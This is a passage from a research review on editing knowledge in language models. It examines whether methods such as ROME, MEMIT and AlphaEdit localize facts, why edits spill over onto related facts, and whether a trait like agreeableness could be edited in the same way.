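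This suggests that MEMIT makes the model produce the new answer partly through computations it didn't use before, as one would expect if edits override stored facts. But the test covered only 20 edits, and the transcoder might fit poorly for other reasons. The result on neighborhood prompts also suggests that these edits stay local, based on measurements inside the network rather than its answers.

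Tracing may be better at identifying the right token than the right layer. Hase and colleagues concede that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average when it builds its edit there than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

Park and Jo later tested which token and which layer to edit in their masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, applying 500 edits at once with a version of MEMIT. Edits worked best at the last subject token, still worked well at the first, and became much less effective at tokens after the subject, which matches the traces. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best layers partly overlapped with the traced ones. Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by testing edits directly instead of relying on the traces.

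Park and Jo also found that a good location doesn't guarantee a successful edit. With one-token answers, edits succeeded in 92 percent of cases in LLaDA and 98 percent in LLaMA-3-8B. With four-token answers, success fell to 89 percent in LLaMA and 27 percent in LLaDA. LLaDA's rate fell so far because they had optimized each edit for a fully masked answer, whereas LLaDA fills in an answer step by step and so has to continue from partly filled ones. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization and edited the same layers, LLaDA's success on four-token answers rose to 73 percent.

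These findings also weaken a common way of confirming a localization. Researchers often locate a component, alter it, and take the resulting change in behavior as proof that they found the right one. But as Hase and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the component is necessary for the change or the best place to edit, since edits elsewhere might work just as well. A study that locates an agreeableness neuron and steers it therefore needs to compare the result with steering other neurons.

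### Comparisons in audio and image models

Two more recent studies are more favorable to tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced and edited facts in Qwen2-Audio, which answers spoken prompts by passing speech through an audio encoder and then a language model. They conclude that edits are better and more specific at layers and words with higher tracing effects, and that tracing is therefore a practical guide to where to edit.

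Their layer comparison doesn't support this very well. It includes only the three layers with the highest tracing effects, so it can't show that those layers beat the rest. Even among the three, the edits mostly don't follow the ranking. The overall scores, which average success on the prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbors, were:

| Part of the model and word | Highest-traced layer | Second | Third |
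|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder, first word of the subject | 71.70 | 73.34 | 73.34 |
| Audio encoder, last word | 71.05 | 70.76 | 68.49 |
| Language model, first word | 51.77 | 32.33 | 51.54 |
| Language model, last word | 56.47 | 57.63 | 63.88 |

The results follow the order that tracing predicts only for the last word in the audio encoder, and those for the last word in the language model follow exactly the opposite order. Tracing better predicts which word to use, at least in the audio encoder, where the first word of the subject had the larger tracing effects and edits based on it scored slightly higher. As with the text models, tracing seems more useful for choosing the position than the layer.

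In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the audio study lacks. They used a trained editing network to edit facts about images, first in the model's last three layers and then in layers chosen by causal tracing. They measured whether the edit carried over to related questions about the same image and left answers to unrelated questions about it unchanged.

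Editing the traced layers raised the generalization score from 70.90 to 75.01 but lowered the locality score from 19.83 to 17.43. The differences are small and come from a single comparison, so they might not hold elsewhere. Editing either set of layers changed more than 80 percent of the unrelated answers about the image.

Gu and colleagues also tried a faster method, which picks the layers whose MLPs most increase the probability of the desired new answer. Tracing is meant to find layers that carry the old answer. The faster method scored 76.25 on related questions and 19.66 on unrelated ones, both better than tracing. This advantage fits the distinction that Hase and colleagues draw between tracing and editing.

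### Facts with a known storage site

Defenders of localization could reply that these experiments test only causal tracing, and that edits would work better where the fact is actually stored. Researchers normally can't check this, because they don't know where a trained model stores a fact. Comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoid the problem by choosing where the model will store its facts before it learns them. They study unlearning, in which researchers try to remove specific information from a trained model. They note that Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already reached a similar conclusion to Hase and colleagues, that successful unlearning does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localization methods select.

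Boglioni and colleagues further trained two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models still learned enough of the personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, to be tested on them, and their general abilities hardly changed.

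The setup supports the idea that many parts of a network could store a fact. The assigned weights were scattered at random through nearly all the layers, yet the models could use them to memorize the details. In preliminary tests, assigning whole neurons and attention heads worked about equally well. But neither model memorized the details reliably when each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights.

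The researchers then tried to make the models forget the people in three of the groups and remember those in the other three. They tested three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers and constrains the update to protect other knowledge.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts of the model where the information to forget and the information to keep differ most.
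- SimNPO trains the model against the unwanted answers without locating them first.

For comparison, they gave a simple training method, which they call OracleGrad, the true list of weights to change.

To score how well a method found the right weights, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the true site would show more sign of targeted change than one from elsewhere. Pure chance gives 0.5. These are the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model:

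| Method | Localization score | Match with answers to forget | Match with answers to keep | Probability of answers to keep | Change in general-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods found the true site, but MemFlex still scored as well as the oracle on most of these measures. The exception was that the model assigned very low probability to the answers it was supposed to keep, even though it still produced them. A locality test that checks only which answer the model gives would have missed this damage.

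The researchers also tested whether the forgotten details could be recovered. They briefly retrained the models on other people's details and then asked 200 times about each person whose details had been forgotten. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex produced many of the forgotten email addresses, and those treated with OracleGrad produced the fewest. For phone and license numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant to recovery as OracleGrad.

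This is the best evidence here that editing at the true site has advantages, but it has important weaknesses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, so they could hardly score well when the true site consisted of single weights scattered at random. Their scores of 0.500 don't show that they would miss a fact concentrated in a few layers. Boglioni and colleagues also relied on earlier findings about which layers AlphaEdit should target, rather than running causal tracing themselves.

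The oracle's advantage is also hard to attribute to location alone, because OracleGrad uses a different training objective from the other methods and changes a limited set of weights. A useful control would apply the same training to an equally large random set of weights outside the true site. If that worked about as well, knowing the site would matter little.

Finally, the experiment made the facts unusually easy to separate, because the details to forget and the details to keep never shared the same assigned weights. An edit to one set of details could therefore leave the other alone. Ordinary training doesn't separate facts this way, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a normal model may not store its memories so locally. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorizes to chosen weights during training instead of trying to find it afterwards.

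## Why a fact edit leaves most other facts alone

Premise 3 was that an edit at a fact's site leaves other behavior unchanged because the fact is separable there. Boglioni and colleagues guaranteed this separability by giving each group of facts its own weights. ROME doesn't guarantee it, because the matrix it edits processes every token of every text. But we can use ROME's formula to calculate how much of an edit reaches any other input to that matrix.

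### Deriving the ROME update

ROME edits the second weight matrix of one MLP, $W$, which returns the value $Wk$ for a key $k$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best possible memory for a large set of key-value pairs, in the sense that it minimizes the total squared error. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are the values, then $W$ satisfies

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

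To insert a fact, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject and a new value $v_*$. For the key, it runs the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averages the neuron vectors at the name's last token. For the value, it searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model give the new object, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", to limit essence drift.

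The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ has to return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. Solving this constrained problem introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, gives the update:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

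$C$ holds the second-order statistics of ordinary keys: how large each entry tends to be, and which entries tend to rise and fall together. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys it computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. The requirement that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

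Multiplying the update by any other key $k$ shows how much the edit changes that key's value:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The vector on the right is the full change the edit makes for its own subject. For every other key $k$, the change is a multiple of this vector. The multiple, which we call the key's overlap with $k_*$, is proportional to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$ because the denominator is the same for all keys.

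### A worked example

Suppose keys have only two entries, $C$ is the identity matrix, and $k_* = (1, 0)$. A key's overlap with $k_*$ is then its first entry. The key $(0, 1)$ has an overlap of 0, so the edit doesn't change its output. The key $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6, so its output changes by 60 percent as much as the output for $k_*$.

In a real model, the entries of ordinary keys are correlated, and $C$ adjusts the update accordingly. Suppose the two entries tend to rise together, with 1 on the diagonal of $C$ and 0.5 elsewhere. The overlap is then the first entry minus half the second:

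| Key | Share of the change, $C$ the identity | Share of the change, entries correlated |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 20% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | −50% |

Keys like $(0.6, 0.8)$ are now more typical than keys like $(0, 1)$, so the update disturbs their outputs less. But the output for the less typical key moves half as far as the output for the subject's key, in the opposite direction. Over all ordinary keys, the average squared overlap is 0.75, compared with 1 for an update that ignored the correlation. ROME can't remove the overlap between keys, but it limits interference by shifting the disturbance toward inputs that the model seldom receives.

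The formula doesn't include the strength of a fact's tracing effect. This suggests that ROME's behavioral locality depends on how distinct the subject's key is from other keys at the edited layer, not on whether causal tracing picked that layer. That would help explain why ROME works at almost every layer and why tracing barely predicted the neighborhood score. It also means that this protection requires a subject with its own key, which a trait doesn't have.

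Tracing could still help indirectly, by identifying the last subject token as the place to compute the key. The formula also describes only the output of one matrix, and later layers determine whether a small change in that output affects the model's answer.

### How distinct real keys are

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same overlap and calculates it for pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. At every layer examined, most overlaps were close to zero, but some were much larger than a normal distribution would produce. A typical edit should therefore barely change most unrelated facts, but it may substantially change a few.

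They attribute the overlaps to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more things than it has dimensions. The network can't make all their directions perpendicular to each other, so it uses nearly perpendicular ones. Larger models came closer to full separation, which suggests that edits to them should interfere less, other things being equal.

In an example from *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), changing the year of the Declaration of Independence also changed the year of the Constitution. Related facts like these may be especially prone to unwanted changes. *ChainEdit* (2025) cites earlier work proposing that facts with similar embeddings are more susceptible, as we would expect if similar embeddings lead to similar keys.

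Small overlaps also add up over many edits, because the total change to an old fact's value is the sum of the changes from each edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the neighborhood score fell continuously over a long series of single edits to GPT-J, with both ROME and MEMIT. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many of its own earlier edits as ROME did.

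*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which is designed to spread the change roughly equally over several adjacent MLP layers so that no single matrix has to change as much. MEMIT also replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares fit that balances the new associations against the old ones, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. For a single fact, the edit still changes each edited matrix's output for another key $k$ in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$.

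MEMIT also solves for many facts in one step, which helps preserve unrelated facts when there are many edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent before editing. After 10,000 ROME edits, made one after another, it was 0.9 percent.

AlphaEdit does more to protect old facts. As *SUIT* (2025) describes, it adds a null-space projection to MEMIT's update, which restricts the update to directions that existing keys hardly use. In the formula, this is meant to reduce the overlap with those keys to zero. However, no such projection can separate two facts that have the same key.

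### What the standard scores measure

Researchers usually judge a fact edit by three scores. Hase and colleagues illustrate the underlying data with Paris and its neighbor Marseille, both of which are in France. Suppose an edit moves Paris to Italy. On CounterFact, each score is the share of prompts that pass the following test:

| Score | Example prompt | The edited model passes if |
|---|---|---|
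| Efficacy | Paris is located in | "Italy" is more probable than "France" |
| Paraphrase | Paris is situated in | "Italy" is more probable than "France" |
| Neighborhood | Marseille is located in | "France" is more probable than "Italy" |

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 for efficacy and 99.1 for paraphrase. Its neighborhood score was lower, but only about 4 points below the unedited model's. That drop is the relevant figure. Park and Jo make a similar point about their own version of the test, where the score depends partly on how well the model knew the neighboring facts before the edit.

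The result also depends on which other facts the researchers test. Before they built CounterFact, Meng and colleagues used zsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests each edit on one randomly chosen unrelated fact. On this test, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. But the random facts were too remote from the edit to reveal the damage, and on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts the same method lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4.

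Neighborhood prompts are similarly limited because they always change the subject, and with it the key, so they test the very separation that ROME's formula provides. The paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject, so the key stays almost the same, which helps explain why ROME does so well on them. None of the three scores includes a different question about Paris, such as which river runs through it. Even so, the same three tests are still used, for example in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026).

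### Other facts about the same subject

ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone, so two facts about Paris have nearly identical keys, whose overlap is close to 1. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) confirmed this by using MEMIT to make pairs of edits to GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed.

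For such facts, locality depends entirely on the new value, which has to change the Space Needle's city without disturbing what later layers extract from the same vector about its height or architect. ROME protects these facts only by penalizing changes to the model's predictions after the prompt "Space Needle is a".

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested whether that is enough. They built a benchmark called EVOKE. Two of its tasks check that the model gives the inserted object when it should, and the other four ask questions whose correct answer has nothing to do with that object. In their example, the edit changes Microsoft's founder from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. The figures are for GPT-J on those four tasks and give the percentage of questions on which the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one:

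| Type of question | Example | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subject, same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84.28 | 79.64 | 82.14 |
| The same, after a sentence stating the edited fact | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 64.81 | 32.57 | 39.32 |
| Same subject, different relation | When was Microsoft founded? | 80.35 | 6.77 | 17.69 |
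| Two-step question | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94.16 | 34.91 | 50.49 |

Only the first row corresponds to the neighborhood score, and it shows little spillover. In the third row, the ROME edit causes the model to prefer the inserted answer on more than 90 percent of questions. The average probability of that answer on same-subject questions rose from 0.63 percent to 54.15 percent. For example, a model in this condition is likely to answer "Steve Jobs" when asked when Microsoft was founded.

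Zhang and colleagues call this overfitting, because the model gives the inserted answer to questions that merely resemble the edited prompt. The difference between the first and third rows suggests that overfitting in ROME comes mostly from the subject and not the relation, as the formula predicts for an edit that uses the subject as its key. The second row shows that even a question about Amazon can get the inserted answer when Microsoft appears earlier in the prompt.

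*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation that fits these results, reporting that ROME and MEMIT work through over-attention, meaning that later attention puts too much weight on the edited information. The old fact also remains in the model after the edit. A sparse mask on the edited weights, trained on a small number of edits, restored the original answers for other edited facts as well. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) likewise found that an edit adds a new association without replacing the old one.

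The problem might be partly fixable. Zhang and colleagues added a constraint to ROME that makes the edited model use the new fact much as an unedited model uses a fact stated in its prompt. The constraint raised the score on same-subject questions from 6.77 to 28.38, still far below the unedited model's 80.35.

These edits inserted false facts, but corrections of real errors might behave better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* with a benchmark called HalluEditBench. They collected facts that three models got wrong, edited in the right answers, and asked other questions about the same subjects. In one example, they corrected the name of OpenAI's chief scientist and then asked who its CEO was. Their locality score is the percentage of answers to such questions that stay the same after the edit.

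On Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, five of the seven methods scored below 40 percent, including ROME, MEMIT and GRACE. GRACE stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the problem isn't specific to weight edits. A variant of fine-tuning did much better, scoring about 80 percent on Mistral.

This score probably exaggerates the damage, because it counts any changed answer as a failure, even if the old answer was wrong. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without editing the model, left only about 60 percent of answers unchanged on Llama3-8B, so some of the changes may come from instability in the model's answers. Instability can't explain the EVOKE results, because there the answers shift specifically toward the one that the edit inserted.

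For facts, then, premise 3 holds fairly well when the other facts are about different subjects, but poorly when they are about the same subject. ROME can separate the Space Needle from other things in Seattle because their keys differ, but it has no comparable way to separate the Space Needle's location from its height.

### Changes that ought to follow from an edit

A fact edit should change some other answers, although so far less change has counted as better. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. They are part of what the edit is meant to change, so they aren't spillover.

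Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. They illustrate these with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds check whether the change spreads far enough:

- Logical generalization: Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Composition with facts about the new object: Carminowe's profession should now appear among the professions of Prince's siblings.
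- Composition with facts about another subject: Carminowe should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Subject aliasing: the model should give the same siblings for "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two check for spillover. Prince's existing sibling, Tyka Nelson, should still be his sibling, and his mother should stay the same.

The researchers tested three editing methods on five models. The methods did poorly on most of these criteria, and none worked as well as stating the new fact in the prompt. Edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Two years later, *ChainEdit* still described logical generalization as the hardest kind of ripple effect.

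These failures make a high neighborhood score less impressive. An edit can leave facts about Marseille unchanged because it changed little more than how the model completes a few phrases about Paris. If an edit makes the model place Rome in France, the model should also place the Colosseum there, but under the formula the change carries over only if the Colosseum's key happens to overlap with Rome's.

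*Keys to Robust Edits* shows that this tension is built into the method. An edit carries over to equivalent wordings only if their keys are similar enough to the edited key, after the same adjustment by $C$. To keep the edit specific, unrelated keys must have little of that similarity. If the edit is to "Prince", the key for "Prince Roger Nelson" must overlap strongly with the edited key, while the keys for other musicians must overlap with it only slightly. Whether both conditions hold depends on how the model arranges its keys, which ROME can't change.

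### Damage outside the prepared tests

The benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 still test relationships that researchers chose in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) argues that such tests can't reveal which facts an update unexpectedly corrupts elsewhere. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) used a broader benchmark that also examines knowledge at the level of embeddings. MEMIT and AlphaEdit often scored above 90 for efficacy on the usual datasets, but methods of this kind scored below 90 on the new benchmark, and sometimes below 60. These scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't directly measure hidden damage, but it suggests that success on the usual tests is a poor guide to what else an edit has changed.

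An edit may also damage abilities that tests of facts don't cover. *Moir* (2026) notes that the standard locality tests use the same kind of facts as the edits, and it collects several cases of damage elsewhere. In one, repeated MEMIT edits reduced a model's mathematical problem-solving to zero. In another, editing lowered the share of generated code that was syntactically valid by up to 86 points. Interference can build up over many edits and cause such a collapse, but the paper also cites a single editing pass that changed less than 1 percent of LLaMA-1's weights and brought its accuracy outside the edited domain close to zero.

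## What a fact edit relies on and a trait lacks

Premise 4 was that traits resemble facts in the ways that matter for editing. Causal tracing, ROME and the usual tests require a target with a subject to corrupt, a short answer to score, neighbors to check, and a key that the model computes on few prompts. A fact has all four. For agreeableness, researchers have to find substitutes, and each substitute changes what the experiment measures.

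### Tracing, scoring and neighbors

Causal tracing works because a few tokens in the prompt identify the subject. But a model can reply warmly or coldly to almost any message, and usually no particular word in the message makes the reply warm. If researchers add noise to the topic of the message, they mainly remove information about that topic.

Researchers could instead write the trait into the prompt, with an instruction such as "You are an agreeable person", and corrupt the word "agreeable". This gives a well-defined trace, but it shows where the model processes an instruction about agreeableness. A weight edit is supposed to change how agreeable the model is without such an instruction, which may depend on other components.

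Tracing and ROME also rely on a short answer. ROME searches for a value that makes "Paris" probable, whereas agreeableness shows in whole replies, and very different replies can be equally agreeable. A forced choice reduces the reply to one word, but a model that picks the agreeable word may not write agreeable replies. A classifier or another language model can score whole replies, but then the edit has no specific target output. Longer targets already cause problems for fact edits, as Park and Jo found with four-token answers.

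Neighbors, the prompts whose answers an edit should leave unchanged, are the hardest to replace for a trait. Benz and colleagues list specificity (only the targeted fact should change) and generality (the change should hold across rephrasings and contexts) among the requirements for a fact edit. Only a small, recognizable set of prompts tests a fact edit's generality, so almost any other prompt can test its specificity. But nearly every prompt tests the generality of a trait edit. An edit that makes a model more agreeable, for example, should change its answers on other subjects too, so prompts about those subjects can't serve as neighbors. A test of specificity has to examine other aspects of the same replies, such as their accuracy.

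### The key dilemma

The model computes something close to the Space Needle's key only when a text mentions the Space Needle or something similar. ROME changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited one, so we can estimate how far an edit reaches across ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary keys, the average squared overlap is

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}\,C\,C^{-1}k_*}{(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)^2} = \frac{1}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

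The average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ over all ordinary keys equals the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. An edit to a key with this average value therefore typically overlaps with the rest of the model's inputs by about $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or a little over 1 percent. Such a small overlap is excellent for a fact edit, but it makes the same method useless for a trait, which has to affect the model's behavior across many inputs.

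At the other extreme, suppose the edited key is the average of all ordinary keys, $\bar{k}$. The average overlap is then

$$\frac{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1}\bar{k}}{\bar{k}^\top C^{-1}\bar{k}} = 1$$

On average, such an edit adds its full change to every output of the layer, much like steering with one fixed vector, whatever the prompt is about.

This suggests a dilemma for anyone who wants to edit a trait in the way ROME edits a fact. The argument is an inference from the formula and from what a trait is, rather than an experimental result:

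1. An edit to one key changes the response to a prompt only if the prompt produces keys that overlap with it.
2. Agreeableness shows on most prompts, so changing the trait means changing the responses to most prompts.
3. An edit to a narrow key changes the responses to a few prompts and leaves the trait as it was.
4. An edit to a key that is active on most prompts can change the trait, but it also changes the input to everything else that the later layers compute on those prompts.

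Therefore an edit of this kind can't be relied on both to change the trait and to stay local.

A trait edit could still stay local in two ways. The model might compute a key that is active only where agreeableness matters, or the edit might use a broad key but add a vector whose only effect in later layers is on agreeableness. There is some reason to doubt that ROME would find such a vector, because it handles other facts about the same subject poorly, and those also depend on the choice of vector.

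In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) reach a similar view about a different disposition, asking needless questions. They write that ROME and MEMIT rewrite a key-value association, which "does not transfer" to a policy that depends on the whole context.

### Two thought experiments

An edit that makes a model agreeable about one topic, such as the band Coldplay, has a subject and therefore a narrow key. The edited model might praise the band and welcome other people's opinions of it, while its replies on other topics stay the same. The edit could also alter the model's stored facts about Coldplay, because they share the key, but otherwise it could be quite local. However, it stays local because it doesn't change the trait itself. We would see a person who was warm only about Coldplay as a fan rather than as an agreeable person.

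Suppose we want a model to be more agreeable everywhere but just as likely to correct errors. A user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, so I'll visit the parliament there." The edited model should reply more warmly than before and still point out that the capital is Canberra. Restricting the edit to certain prompts can't separate these two requirements, because both apply to the same message. The edit would need a key that is active when the model sets its tone but not when it determines whether to object, or a value that affects only tone.

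Evidence from prompted personas suggests that separating agreeableness from sycophancy is difficult in many models but not impossible. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas and had each model rate the personas' agreeableness with a standard questionnaire. They then measured sycophancy, the tendency to validate users even when doing so makes answers less accurate, with 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87.

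The other four showed no positive link. One of them agreed with everything under every persona, and in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model tested, the correlation was −0.48. Personas also often made models less sycophantic. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the strongest correlation, had an average sycophancy score of 0.05 with personas and 0.36 without.

These results come from instructions in the prompt, so they don't show what a weight edit would do. Part of the correlation may also follow from the definitions, because the questionnaire counts a preference for avoiding conflict as agreeableness, and agreeing with someone's opinion is one way to avoid conflict. These prompts mostly don't test the separate matter of correcting a factual error.

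### Whether a trait could have its own key

One objection to the dilemma is that a key in a middle layer is a pattern of neuron activity, so it can represent anything the model has computed by that point, not just words in the prompt. The prompt doesn't name agreeableness, but the model might still represent something like "this person would like me to give way". Niu and colleagues' neuron for plurals shows that a tendency found in many sentences can correspond to a small part of the model.

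Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows that a key can depend on the context and not just the current word. In a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, he installed an attention head that marks a certain token and, two layers higher, a neuron that responds to the mark. The edit took effect only where the token had occurred earlier in the text. He also trained models with activation functions that never let a neuron switch off completely. In those models, an association installed in one neuron "arrives everywhere at once", and he needed a second change to confine it. So an edit can be limited to certain contexts if the network has a signal for them, but whether a token occurred earlier is a far simpler condition than whether this is a moment to be accommodating.

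To show that agreeableness has its own key, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

- An internal state is active when agreeableness is at stake, across topics and wordings, and inactive otherwise.
- Changing that state changes agreeableness on new prompts, while equally large changes in random directions don't.
- Other aspects of the same replies, such as whether the model corrects an error, stay the same.
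- A weight edit that uses the state as its key has the same effects.

Zavattari and colleagues came close to this for models' habit of asking needless questions. In five models, changing the activations along one direction turned 72 to 100 percent of such questions into correct actions, whereas random directions almost never did. But when they trained only the weights in the layers they had located, the result reliably met their criteria in just one of the five models. Unlike agreeableness, their task also has a single token at which the model decides whether to ask or act.

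In the strongest counterexample to the dilemma, *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) give personality a subject by using the word "I" or "me" in the model's own answer. One of their prompts asks whether emotional or factual arguments are more persuasive and begins the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by". They then apply r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, with "I" as the subject and "factual" as the new object. They make 12 edits for each trait because they consider personality too diffuse for a single edit.

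The effects extended well beyond the edited questions. Hwang and colleagues had the models reply to messages from ordinary emotional conversations, and GPT-4o scored how strongly the replies expressed the trait. Edits against agreeableness lowered the score from 0.826 to 0.651 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 0.854 to 0.652 in Mistral-7B. General damage to the models' usual friendliness could produce the same drop, but it is less likely to be the full explanation because other edits raised the scores for the traits they targeted. In Qwen, edits toward "thinking" (the Myers-Briggs term for deciding by logic) raised the thinking score from 0.365 to 0.620, and edits toward its opposite, "feeling", raised the feeling score from 0.635 to 0.726.

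This shows that ROME-style edits can shift something like a trait. They probably work because "I" is a broad key. It appears in a large share of conversational replies and in users' messages about themselves, so the dilemma predicts side effects in conversation. Hwang and colleagues' tests give little information about these side effects. Ratings of fluency and coherence mostly held up, as did scores on a programming test, but code rarely needs the word "I". The trait scores cover only the targeted traits, so they don't show whether a less agreeable model also became less conscientious or less accurate. In one example, a user mentions watching TV after a good day at work, and the "thinking" model begins its reply with "You have an interesting perspective."

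### PersonalityEdit and opinions on named topics

A different solution is to give each trait edit an ordinary subject. *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* does this with its benchmark, PersonalityEdit. Each edit pairs a topic, such as Coldplay or the French city of Arras, with a target trait (extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism). After the edit, the model's answer to a question like "What do you think of Arras?" should express the target trait more strongly, while its answers about all other topics should stay the same.

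The researchers chose 2,000 fairly popular topics and had GPT-4 write opinions on each that express the three traits. For Arras, GPT-4 wrote a recommendation to visit to express extraversion, and a doubt that even beautiful places bring happiness to express neuroticism. The researchers used 1,600 topics for training, 200 for development and 200 for testing.

Two of the benchmark's measures use the probabilities that the edited model gives to these prewritten opinions. Edit success covers the edited topic, and drawdown measures unwanted change on the other topics. The remaining measures assess the opinions the model writes itself. Accuracy is the share of these new opinions that a trained classifier assigns to the target trait. The Target Personality Edit Index (TPEI) compares the classifier's output before and after the edit to measure how far the opinion moved toward the target. GPT-4 also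 rates each opinion against adjectives that describe the trait.

The paper tests four methods, none of which is locate-then-edit. MEND uses a trained network to turn a single example into a weight update. SERAC leaves the weights alone and handles the edited topic with a small additional model. IKE puts examples in the prompt, and the simplest method just instructs the model to show the trait. Lower drawdown is better, and higher is better for the rest:

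| Model | Method | Edit success | Drawdown | Accuracy | TPEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEND | 55.49 | 1.11 | 35.50 | 0.507 |
| GPT-J | SERAC | 64.09 | 0.41 | – | – |
| GPT-J | Instruction | 38.43 | 12.23 | 34.50 | 2.791 |
| GPT-J | IKE | 47.42 | 2.74 | 39.25 | 3.075 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEND | 48.61 | 0.79 | 29.82 | 0.207 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SERAC | 51.74 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Instruction | 35.33 | 23.83 | 68.50 | 2.721 |
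| Llama-2-7B-chat | IKE | 45.75 | 14.11 | 72.00 | 3.154 |

MEND and SERAC score best on the measures that use prewritten text. But SERAC couldn't produce fluent opinions, and MEND's accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three traits, even after the researchers removed its incoherent answers. The researchers conclude that edit success and drawdown may be unreliable for this kind of task. MEND's low drawdown is weak evidence that the trait edit was local, because the edit hardly changed the trait the model expressed.

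On Llama-2-7B-chat, the two prompting methods changed the expressed trait far more but also had much higher drawdown. The dilemma predicts this trade-off, but the methods differ in too many other ways to attribute it to how broadly each one acts.

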